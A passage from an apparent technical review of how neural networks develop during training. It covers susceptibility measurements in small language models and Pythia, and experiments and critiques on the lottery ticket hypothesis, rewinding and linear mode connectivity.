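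Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for each head in the two-layer language model, using individual tokens in context as the new data. They then looked for the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation. The main combination, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, reflected a general tendency for all heads to support or suppress the same tokens. The next accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the induction circuit and the current-token head in models trained from four different seeds. This is a useful check on the method because the induction circuit was already known.

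Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed these responses through training. They drew maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, placing tokens close together if they had similar susceptibilities across the heads. At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. By step 17,500, tokens that complete repeated sequences had separated from the others. The response to these tokens grew slowly from around step 2,000, then faster before step 10,000.

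Wang and colleagues also found a previously undescribed group in the maps, which they called the spacing fin. It consists of spaces and similar tokens that follow other spaces. A token's position along the fin depends on how many spaces come before it, which suggests that the network counts them. The overall maps were similar in all four seeds. But the researchers can't fully explain how the counting works, and the fin may be prominent because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces. The evidence for the fin is weaker than for the multigram circuit, where the researchers used path patching to test a specific connection.

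In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. An asterisk that means multiplication, for example, belongs to a different cluster from one that marks italics. Different variable names that follow a multiplication sign belong to the same cluster. The clusters therefore seem to reflect a token's function as well as its identity.

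Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that are each active only occasionally. The comparison used features from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so it is only a rough check. When Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters held together, while random groups of tokens did not. A new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, possibly because sampling becomes harder. These results describe trained models and do not show when each response formed.

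### Changing the data to test the measurements

If susceptibilities capture how data shape a network, they should also predict the effect of changing the data and retraining. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change in the network and calculate the smallest change to the data that should produce it. In the two-layer language model, giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This confirms that the method finds relevant tokens, although we would expect more training on repeated sequences to help induction anyway.

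In a second task, networks judged sequences of brackets. A network could check whether the brackets were properly nested, or just whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The sequence ")(" passes the second test but fails the first. Both rules fitted the original training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, changed the data accordingly and trained new networks. The proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as predicted.

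This is a stronger test because the two solutions had the same training loss. However, the most useful examples were sequences that were almost nested or had almost equal counts, which a person might have chosen without the theory. By changing the data, Wang and Murfet also suppressed the spacing fin and produced a similar one for delimiters. They acknowledge relying on an unproven link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. Their results support that link in these cases but don't rule out other explanations for why the changes worked.

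Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with percolation in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. The density parameter for occupied sites ranged from 0.35 to 0.6. They calculated a susceptibility using only the losses at critical sites, which are those that, given what the network has already seen, must be occupied for such a cluster to exist. This susceptibility suggested that sparser grids would make percolation easier to learn.

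New training runs confirmed this. Networks learned faster when the data favoured low densities and more slowly when the data favoured high ones. The ordinary loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this result as clearly. The susceptibility for all sites mostly reflected how well the network had adjusted to the range of densities, so measuring the relevant part of the loss gave the useful prediction.

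Hitchcock and colleagues' other experiment used a transformer that predicted the motion of colliding particles in a box. They measured its response to data with stronger collision forces. For the attention heads, which carry information between particles, this susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions would raise the expected loss. It quickly turned negative as the network learned to handle collisions. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so the component measurement clearly detected a change that the global one missed. However, the researchers knew in advance which capability and which component to examine, and they did not systematically test how much the results depend on the sampler's settings.

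### Four ways the programme could fail

In their 2023 research plan, Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways that studying networks through phase transitions could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent to explain most of a network's structure, too frequent to sort through, too large to analyse separately, or too isolated to combine into an account of the final network.

The evidence is mixed on whether transitions are too infrequent. The collision-handling result involved a rapid change, but one head developed copy-suppression gradually, and the response to induction patterns began slowly. No study here measures what share of a network's structures form in transitions. Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study. John Wentworth, another commenter on the plan, argued that they matter even if much else changes gradually, because sudden changes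 are the ones observers cannot extrapolate from earlier behaviour.

Refined measurements help if transitions are frequent, because they can separate changes that overlap in the whole network's curve, but they also produce many more curves to examine. Sorting sixteen heads into four types is manageable, but Pythia-14M responds to hundreds of patterns, and nobody has yet shown how to decide which of so many changes are worth studying.

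There is better evidence that the structures are not too isolated. The multigram circuit connects heads in different layers, and its formation changed what the earlier heads did. Gordon and colleagues also found networks of linked clusters. In HTML, for example, separate clusters cover the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag, and predicting a later part depends on the earlier ones. But they inferred these links from token order in the text and did not trace signals inside the model. Combining such links into a quantitative account of a whole network is still a goal.

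Hoogland and colleagues were more confident that transitions would not be too large. They cited work in which networks performed very well even when training was restricted to a space of very few dimensions, and a finding that classifiers with k categories tend to learn in a slowly changing space of k dimensions. The success of pruning, the lottery ticket hypothesis and research on fine-tuning seemed to support the same conclusion.

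These arguments concern more than one kind of locality. A change in one dimension can still involve every weight, for example if all 3 million move in fixed proportions. The measurements of heads are more direct, but their results are mixed. The induction circuit uses five of the model's sixteen heads, including the current-token head, while the multigram circuit may involve the other eleven. Wang and colleagues also could not assign the spacing fin to a small group of heads.

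A winning ticket shows that a small set of weights can learn the task when trained alone, but in the full network many other weights could still change and contribute during the same transition.

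## Trainable subnetworks and when in training they appear

Frankle and Carbin state the lottery ticket hypothesis for a network f(x; θ) with input x, a list of weights θ and random initial values θ₀. A mask m is a list of the same length that contains only zeros and ones. The product m⊙θ₀, taken entry by entry, sets some initial weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If θ₀ is (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and m is (1, 0, 0, 1), then m⊙θ₀ is (0.3, 0, 0, 0.5). The mask stays fixed during training, so the weights it sets to zero stay at zero, as if they had been removed.

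Suppose the full network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest loss on held-out validation data at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork, trained from m⊙θ₀ on the same data, reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask for which

j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|.

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, which must be far smaller than the total number of weights, |θ|. A subnetwork that trained equally well from any random weights would also meet these three conditions, so the claim that the original initial weights matter needs a separate experiment.

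### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found their masks by the following procedure:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

After n rounds of pruning 20% of the remaining weights, about 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Each round requires a complete training run. Pruning to the final size in one step takes much less computation and also produced winning tickets, but iterative pruning produced smaller ones.

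A winning ticket consists of weights from before training, but researchers use fully trained networks to choose which weights to keep. The experiments therefore show that a trainable subnetwork was present at the start, but not that anyone could have identified it then.

### Results on small image classifiers

The first test used LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on the MNIST handwritten digits. A subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. At 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, speed and accuracy were back to the full network's level, and further pruning made the subnetwork worse.

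For the control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. These networks learned more slowly with each round of pruning. With 21% of the weights remaining, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control's accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the winning ticket's did so only at 2.9%.

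The effects were larger in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Weights in full network | Largest speed-up | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times, with 8.8% of weights left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
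| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

The control was less clear here, because moderately pruned Conv-2 and Conv-4 networks with new random weights kept their accuracy or even improved. Part of the benefit therefore came from the arrangement of the connections, regardless of their initial values.

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in a winning ticket moved further during training than the network's other weights, so the ticket does not start close to its trained values. They suggest that its initial values may instead lie in a part of the loss landscape that suits the training algorithm.

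### Larger networks and higher learning rates

The procedure failed on two deeper networks at their usual learning rate of 0.1. These were VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and a small residual network with 271,000 weights, which later papers call ResNet-20. At this rate, the pruned VGG-19 networks did no better with their original initial weights than with new ones.

At a learning rate of 0.01 the original weights helped again, but the full networks were less accurate, so the subnetworks had a lower accuracy to match. The best small ResNet subnetworks reached 89.5% at this rate, while the full network reached 90.5% at the higher one. With warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, VGG-19 had winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1, in subnetworks as small as 1.5% of its weights. Warmup also produced winning tickets for the small ResNet at 0.03, but no setting that Frankle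 and Carbin tried did so at 0.1.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) meanwhile reported in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* that pruned networks train well from new random weights. In VGG-19, they could remove up to 80% of the weights, randomly reinitialize the rest, and still match the full network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the initial values mattered when they pruned much further. A network with 20 million weights may have so much spare capacity that a fifth of it can learn the task from almost any initial values.

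Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, argue that some reported winning tickets matched full networks only when those networks were poorly trained. They trained ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 epochs, the ticket appeared to match the full network, with 87.1% accuracy against 88.0%. After 160 epochs, the gap had widened, with the ticket at 87.4% and the full network at 89.6%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

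They proposed a stricter definition, in which a ticket must come close to the accuracy of a well-trained full network and be clearly more accurate than both the same mask with new weights and a small dense network of equal size. Existing methods found no tickets that met this definition, although some subnetworks met a slightly looser one. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis as originally tested, but part of the effect of the initial weights remains. Even after 160 epochs at the low learning rate, the ticket was 4.5 points more accurate than the same mask with new weights.

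### Rewinding

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, dealt with the failures by changing step 4 of the procedure. They trained the full network for a short time, saved its weights θₖ at step k, and reset the surviving weights to θₖ instead of θ₀ in every round. This change, known as rewinding, produces the subnetwork m⊙θₖ.

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how long a network must train before resetting works. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, resetting the weights to their values at step 0 or step 250 did not produce sparse subnetworks that matched the full network, but resetting to step 2,000 did. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, steps 0 and 1,250 failed and step 5,000 worked. With a suitable rewind point, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy using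 a tenth of its weights.

Rewinding supports a weaker claim than the original one. All the weights train together during the first k steps, including those the mask later removes, so the values in θₖ depend on the whole network. For ResNet-50, the experiments show that a trainable sparse subnetwork exists soon after the start of training. They don't show that one exists at initialization, but they don't rule it out either, since iterative magnitude pruning is only one way of searching.

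### Instability analysis

To find out why the first few thousand steps matter, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network to step k, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the loss or error at points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If it rises along the way, the height of the rise is the barrier. In the notation of Paul and colleagues, for final weights w and w′ with test error E, the barrier is the smallest ε for which

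E(γw + (1 − γ)w′) ≤ γE(w) + (1 − γ)E(w′) + ε

at every γ between 0 and 1. The network is stable at step k if this barrier is close to zero. In practice, they required it to be smaller than the usual variation in error between separate training runs.

The two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)² shows the difference between a low barrier and a high one. On the line between the minima (1, 1) and (2, ½), the loss never exceeds 0.016. The setting (−1, −1) is also a minimum, but the line from there to (1, 1) passes through the saddle at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. If training starts very close to the saddle, a tiny push can determine whether the weights become positive or negative. Once both weights have reached 0.3, the same push no longer changes the outcome.

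ResNet-20 became stable about 3% of the way through training on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 about 20% of the way through training on ImageNet. Before that point, the order of the data can change which region of the loss landscape the run ends in. After it, runs with different data orders end in the same linearly connected region.

Stability also explains why resetting to θ₀ can fail. The mask comes from the weights at the end of one run, so it suits the region where that run ended. If retraining from θ₀ can end in a different region, the mask may be useless there. Consistent with this, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found that sparse subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy when the subnetworks themselves were stable, and fell short when they were not.

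The subnetwork's stability is distinct from the full network's. Paul and colleagues found that pruning could succeed from rewind points at which the full network was not yet stable, whereas *Model Merging*, a 2026 work on combining trained networks, states that the sparsest subnetworks reach full accuracy only once the full network is, by that work's criterion, robust to the order of the data. Paul and colleagues explain that a network with 80% of its weights left still has many good solutions, so the first round of pruning can move to a different region without losing accuracy. If their ResNet-50 runs had the usual 90 epochs and batches of 1,024 images, step 5,000 came at about 4% of training, well before the 20% at which the full network becomes stable.

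In ResNet-20, two runs can start from identical weights and still end in different regions, so the initial weights alone do not determine the final region. An early period of training determines it, and the sparse subnetworks that pruning finds become trainable at around the same time. Networks in different regions may still have learned the same function. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute exactly the same function despite the barrier between them.

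The onset of stability also differs from the boundaries in an LLC curve. From that point the final region is fixed, but the network may still pass through several plateaus and transitions before reaching it. These experiments used image classifiers and did not track the LLC, so they cannot show whether stability begins at the boundary of a developmental stage.

### What the mask encodes

A mask restricts training to the settings in which every removed weight is zero. With three weights, removing one leaves a plane through the origin. In a large network, the mask leaves a flat subspace with one dimension per surviving weight. Paul and colleagues asked what makes one of these subspaces better than another.

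"Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (Paul et al., 2022) compared the trained solution from each round of pruning with the solution from the next. At high sparsity, whenever both matched the full network's accuracy, there was no error barrier on the straight line between them. When pruning went too far and accuracy dropped, a barrier appeared. The paper concluded that a successful mask picks out a subspace that still passes through the low-error region around the current solution. This region can be curved, since in ResNet-50 there was no barrier between successive solutions, but there was one between the earliest and the sparsest.

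Paul and colleagues attribute training's return to that region to robustness, not to the mask. Each new mask sets more of the rewind point's weights to zero, which moves the point some distance. When they instead moved the rewind point the same distance in a random direction and trained from there, the network still reached the same connected region, provided the original rewind point was one from which pruning succeeded. Training from such a point therefore tolerates much larger disturbances than a change in data order.

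Their analysis also explains why pruning has to be gradual. Suppose a trained network has D remaining weights, and pruning a fraction f of them moves it a distance R. If the error rises quadratically around the solution, with curvature hᵢ in direction i, one can move a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/hᵢ) in that direction before the error rises by ε. For a random subspace, the new mask probably still meets the low-error region if

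f < (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

Each direction contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the sum. A flat direction, where rᵢ is much larger than R, contributes almost 1, and a steep one almost 0. If rᵢ is 2R in a fifth of the directions and R/10 in the rest, the limit is about 17%. Pruning more weights at once increases R, which lowers the limit.

This formula predicted well when random pruning would fail. Removing the smallest weights worked slightly better than predicted, and Paul and colleagues found that these weights tend to lie along flatter directions. The landscape also became steeper as the network got sparser, so later rounds could remove only a smaller fraction of the weights. By adjusting the fraction in each round, they pruned one network to the usual sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

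Retraining between pruning rounds produces new small weights to remove. This happens both with weight rewinding, which returns the weights to their early values, and with learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values and repeats the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. Ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces fewer small weights and fails sooner. A sparse, accurate network can therefore be found without returning to early weight values, but returning to them matters for testing whether that network could have been trained from near the start.

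### Finding tickets early

Researchers originally hoped to identify winning tickets before training and save most of the computation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that lottery tickets have little practical relevance because they are so hard to identify in advance, and quotes Frankle himself as saying he no longer recommends them as a research area. He questions how interesting the problem is but does not dispute that the tickets exist.

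Methods that prune at initialization usually score each weight separately, for example by estimating how much its removal would change the loss. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) argues that this ignores how weights depend on each other. For many of these methods, shuffling the mask within each layer also doesn't worsen the pruned network's performance, which suggests that they identify how many weights each layer needs but not which ones.

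Concrete Ticket Search chooses the whole mask together. It trains the network briefly, freezes the weights, and gives each one a probability of being kept. It then adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent so that the sparse network's outputs stay close to the full network's. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, Arora and Teuscher report these results:

| Method | When it chooses the mask | Epochs of computation | Test accuracy |
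|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | After repeated full training runs | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | At about 5% of training | 320 | 80.3% |
| Quick version of the same search | At about 5% of training | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow (scores weights separately) | At initialization | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP (scores weights separately) | At initialization | 160 | 67.7% |

At a still higher sparsity of 99.3%, the search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative pruning reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. The search's advantage over iterative pruning is clear only at sparsities this extreme.

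These networks are not winning tickets in the original sense, because a fully trained ResNet-20 exceeds 90%. But the results show that one can choose a good mask 5% of the way through training without seeing the final weights. When the search was run at initialization, the resulting mask also did better with the original weights than with new random ones, which is evidence that the initial values carry some useful information even at a learning rate of 0.1. The search relies heavily on the training data, so this information lies in the combination of weights and data.

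Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied what a winning ticket preserves in a toy network whose features and internal codes are known. A code is the pattern across the network's channels that represents a feature. They found that tickets correspond to places where the initial pattern is already close to the final code and interferes little with the codes for other features. Choosing weights by this closeness often worked better than established pruning methods. This need not contradict the finding that winning-ticket weights move a long way, since a pattern can keep its shape while its individual weights grow. But the result comes from a setting designed to be easy to interpret.

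*Feature Lottery?* (2026) studies something similar in the features that sparse autoencoders extract from another network's activity. It ranks the features by how consistently each responds to one part of speech. The correlation with the final ranking was 0.41 for the ranking at 5% of training and 0.16 for the ranking at the first sign of a transition. The early ranking therefore helps predict which features will do best, but most of the final order is not yet settled at that point. The comparison with winning tickets is only an analogy, because the study did not prune the features and retrain them alone.

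### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) gave each weight a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, and iteratively pruned three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In almost all cases, the pruned networks matched the full ones until about 90% of the weights were gone.

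In the control experiments, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 came close to the winning ticket's accuracy with either new initial weights or a mask shuffled within each layer. Most of the benefit in these networks came from keeping the right proportion of weights in each layer. In a small vision transformer, only the original mask combined with the original initial weights worked well. The evidence that initial weights matter is therefore stronger for the transformer, but the error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained networks, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

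Kuhn and colleagues also transferred tickets from ordinary networks to Bayesian ones. For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the transferred tickets did about as well as tickets found in the Bayesian networks, but the transformer's did worse than the ordinary version. These experiments do not test the Bayesian transitions of singular learning theory, because a separate bell curve for each weight approximates the posterior only crudely and cannot represent one that is divided between distant regions.

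### Strong lottery tickets and language models

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is instead that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that perform well without any training. This is plausible because pruning can select random connections whose combined effect approximates a desired weight. Even twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and for any chosen target in that range, at least one subset is very likely to have a sum extremely close to it.

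Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended earlier proofs to attention. An attention head uses one weight matrix to form queries and another to form keys, but only their product affects where it attends. The same is true of the two matrices that carry information to the output. Pruning two wide random matrices can approximate any such product. For input dimension d, H heads and permitted error ε, the width needed grows roughly as d · log(H·d^(3/2)/ε), so halving the error requires only a fixed amount of extra width. The proof also covers whole transformers without normalization layers.

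This theorem is about what random weights can represent, and it does not depend on gradient descent. A suitable mask exists for any target network of the right form, even one that computes something useless, and choosing the mask takes the place of training. Strong tickets therefore have no bearing on plateaus, when circuits form, or whether a subnetwork can learn. Arora and Teuscher note that the masks from Edge-popup, a method for finding good untrained subnetworks, do not respond well to further training.

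The theorem does not involve training a subnetwork, so it leaves the original hypothesis untested for language models. EarlyBERT (2021) and other papers have reported trainable tickets in attention-based models, but a direct test on a current large model would be extremely expensive, because removing 90% of the weights at 20% of the remaining weights per round takes 11 rounds, each with its own training run. The two-layer language model with 3 million parameters would be more practical to test. Its stages are already known, so rewinding it to checkpoints before and after each stage boundary could show whether trainable subnetworks appear with a particular stage.

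## Does training search among subnetworks?

Pruning experiments show that trainable sparse subnetworks exist at or soon after initialization. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket conjecture adds that, in ordinary training, "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". They called this conjecture "untested" and left open whether a network needs a winning ticket to learn, and whether having one is enough.

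The conjecture is also meant to explain why large networks train easily. Like a person who buys many lottery tickets, a large network has more chances of holding a winner. This explanation depends on three premises:

1. Sufficiency: if a network contains a subnetwork that would succeed when trained alone, the whole network succeeds.
2. Independence: each subnetwork succeeds or fails regardless of the others.
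3. Scaling: the chance of success therefore grows very quickly with the number of subnetworks.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that none of these premises holds in general. They announced the work as an opinion piece titled *Lottery Tickets are Misleading!*, but it includes new experiments. They also collected more than thirty passages from papers, blog posts and lecture slides that explain the success of large networks by the number of subnetworks inside them. Frankle and Carbin made the scaling argument themselves, but most writers only imply independence, so the experiments are stronger evidence against the popular version of the conjecture than against its original wording.

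### Adding neurons to a winning ticket

The main test of sufficiency trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network with two inputs, four hidden ReLU neurons and one output. A student with four hidden neurons can copy the teacher exactly, so success means the loss falls to practically zero. Martinelli and colleagues followed the gradient with a high-precision solver until progress stopped, which made them less likely to mistake a long plateau for a permanent failure.

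Of 100 students with random initial weights, seven succeeded. Martinelli and colleagues treated the initial weights of these seven as winning tickets and placed each one inside larger students with one, two or three additional neurons. They gave the new neurons random weights, with 30 draws for each ticket and size. Only about 65% of the students with one additional neuron succeeded, whereas all of the larger students would have succeeded if a winning ticket were sufficient.

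Adding a single random neuron made about a third of the runs fail, even though the four original neurons had the same starting weights as in a run known to succeed. Good initial weights therefore do not guarantee success. They may well have helped, since the success rate was still far above the original students' 7%, although the additional neuron probably raised the rate too.

The second test used Conv-6, one of the image classifiers in which Frankle and Carbin had found winning tickets. Martinelli and colleagues pruned it on CIFAR-10 for 21 rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. They then restored a random half of the pruned connections and gave them initial values that would interfere with the ticket as much as possible.

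To find these values, they first calculated the ticket's initial gradient when it was alone in the network. They then adjusted the restored weights for 5,000 steps to make the ticket's gradient in the larger network point as close to the opposite direction as possible. Then they trained the whole network normally.

These networks were less accurate than the tickets alone at all but the highest levels of sparsity, where Martinelli and colleagues suspect the additional capacity outweighed the interference. They consider the interference weak because it targets only the first training step. However, the adjustment can also make the restored weights larger, which may be harmful in itself.

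When Martinelli and colleagues gave the restored connections ordinary random values, the networks did as well as the tickets alone or slightly better. They argue that one counterexample is enough to refute a general property. That is correct if the claim is that a winning ticket guarantees success. But the other weights in an ordinary network start at random values, not adversarial ones, so a defender of the conjecture could make the weaker claim that a winning ticket usually succeeds under normal conditions, which the CIFAR-10 results don't contradict. The teacher-student experiment is stronger evidence against the conjecture, because the additional neurons were random and many runs still failed.

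### Why subnetworks are not independent

Subnetworks of the same network share weights. For example, a hidden layer of eight neurons contains 70 different sets of four, and only 35 of the 2,415 possible pairs of sets have no neuron in common. Each neuron belongs to 35 sets, so poor initial weights in one neuron affect half of them.

Even subnetworks with no weights in common affect each other, because they all learn from the error of the network's combined output. The two-weight example shows how this works if we add a second pair of weights, so that the loss is

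L = (1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)².

The slope for a₁ is −2b₁(1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂), which depends on the second pair as well as the first. Suppose a₁ and b₁ both start at 0.1. If the first pair trains alone, its product rises from 0.01 to 1 and the loss falls to zero. If it trains with a second pair whose weights both start at 1.5, the combined output starts too large, so gradient descent reduces both products. The loss again falls to zero, but the second product, which falls from 2.25 to almost 1, supplies nearly all of the output. The first falls from 0.01 to about 0.004, even though that pair would have solved the task alone.

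Martinelli and colleagues make the same argument for networks in general. Adding neurons changes the output and therefore the error. In a network with several layers, it can also change the signals and gradients that other neurons receive. A subnetwork's result in isolation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do inside the full network.

### The predicted and observed benefit of width

If sufficiency and independence both held, we could calculate how much a wider network should help. Sufficiency means that the full network can fail only if every subnetwork inside it would fail alone. Let p₀ be the probability that one subnetwork fails, and N the number of subnetworks. If their results are independent, the probability that all of them fail is p₀ multiplied by itself N times, so

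P(full network fails) ≤ p₀^N.

For a task that needs four neurons, a hidden layer of width m contains N = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24 sets of four. This gives 5 sets at width five, 15 at width six, 35 at width seven and 70 at width eight. If p₀ is 0.5, the predicted probability of failure at width eight is at most about 10⁻²¹. Counting connections instead of neurons makes the prediction even more extreme. With two inputs and one output, each hidden neuron has three connections, so four neurons use 12 of the 15 connections at width five. There are 455 ways to choose 12 connections from 15, which lowers the predicted failure rate at that width to about 10⁻¹³⁷.

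Martinelli and colleagues tested the prediction with a different four-neuron teacher. They trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven and took the failure rate at width four as p₀. They plot this rate without stating its value, so 0.5 is only an illustration here. Failures became rarer as width increased, but far more slowly than either way of counting predicts, so the premises cannot all be true. The gap is too large for the dependence between subnetworks to be a small correction.

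They also considered two more cautious ways to count tickets. One includes only sets of four that have no neurons in common, so a layer of width eight holds two tickets. The other treats each neuron as a separate ticket that learns one feature with a fixed probability, and the network succeeds if at least four neurons do. With p₀ = 0.5, the predicted failure rates are:

| What counts as a ticket | Width 5 | Width 6 | Width 7 | Width 8 |
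|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of four neurons | 3% | 0.003% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ % | 10⁻¹⁹ % |
| A single neuron | 18% | 6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Sets of four with no neurons in common | 42% | 35% | 30% | 25% |

(For the last row, the calculation follows Martinelli and colleagues in allowing fractions of a set, so width six counts as one and a half tickets.) When they used the measured p₀ in these formulas, the observed failure rates lay between the predictions for single neurons and for separate sets. Both versions are much closer to the data than the original, but neither fits exactly. Both still assume that one good ticket, or enough good neurons, guarantees success.

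In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) also found a limited benefit from width, in a theoretical analysis of students whose neurons square their input instead of using a ReLU. Giving the student more neurons than the teacher only modestly shortened its time on a plateau. This result is about speed, not the probability of success, so it does not test the formula directly. But if training searched among subnetworks, whose number grows rapidly with width, we would expect width to have a larger effect on both.

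Width still matters, since wider students succeeded more often. Martinelli and colleagues attribute the benefit to escape dimensions, the new directions in parameter space through which a larger network can leave a poor minimum.

### How the hypothesis can hold without the conjecture

Martinelli and colleagues think experiments have thoroughly confirmed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They use the point at which pruning chooses the mask to explain why the hypothesis can be true even if the conjecture is false.

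Iterative magnitude pruning chooses the mask after training, so if the pruned network works well, the remaining weights must be able to learn the task from their early values, and the removed weights must have ended up with little influence in the full network. The conjecture keeps only the first condition. It assumes that a good subnetwork will succeed inside the full network, but this also requires the other weights to reach values that don't interfere with it.

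The five-neuron students show why both conditions matter. An exact copy of the teacher needs only four neurons, so the extra neuron's contribution has to disappear or merge with another's. If it disappears, pruning the neuron leaves a four-neuron network, which may be a winning ticket. In about 35% of the runs, the student never copied the teacher even though it contained a winning ticket from the start. Researchers who prune only successfully trained networks would miss those failures. They could find a winning ticket in every network they pruned and wrongly conclude that having one guarantees success.

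A ticket retrained on its own may also develop differently than it did within the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit compared the trained full network with the trained ticket in one representative run of their toy network, whose internal codes are known. The task was to evaluate a logical formula made up of four-variable clauses. The full network reached 97.8% accuracy and the ticket 96.3%, but their codes were arranged quite differently. In one case, training the ticket moved a clause's code to another neuron, apparently because the first neuron already carried several other codes.

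This partly supports the conjecture, because training the full network did select among places where the initial pattern was already close to a useful code. But it rejected many of these places, especially at crowded neurons. Whether a place developed therefore depended on what else the same neuron had to represent, which contradicts the premise that the candidates are independent.

### Pruning as a form of optimization

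John Wentworth raised an earlier objection to the conjecture in 2021, in response to Daniel Kokotajlo's version of it. Kokotajlo had written that a random network already contains a subnetwork that is fairly good at the task, and that training strengthens this subnetwork while weakening the rest. Kokotajlo later expressed doubts about this description.

Wentworth considers a network that learns to recognize dogs. If one neuron already responded to dogs at initialization, gradient descent could easily learn to rely on it, and the lottery would describe training well. He finds this plausible for very simple features such as edges but doubts it for dogs, because there are so many possible functions that even a huge random network is unlikely to contain a neuron that computes one particular complicated function.

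A subnetwork that recognizes dogs after pruning may not respond to dogs at all before pruning, because its neurons also receive signals from the connections that the mask would remove. In that case, gradient descent wouldn't particularly tend to strengthen those neurons. The subnetwork recognizes dogs only after someone has chosen which connections to remove, and choosing them well is itself a form of optimization.

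Wentworth imagines a network with many connections between each pair of neurons, where the connections' weights are successive powers of two. By keeping only the right connections, we could produce almost any total weight between any two neurons, and so build any circuit of that size. But it would be odd to say the original network already contained something useful.

In their toy network, Bebchuk and Shavit kept the quarter of the weights that had the largest absolute values after training, and reset them to their initial values. Accuracy jumped to 85.6% before any retraining. When they applied the same mask to the trained weights, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.5%. Removing weights changed the codes throughout the network, creating useful ones when the remaining weights had their initial values and destroying some when they had their trained values, so the mask did much more than reveal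 a subnetwork that already worked.

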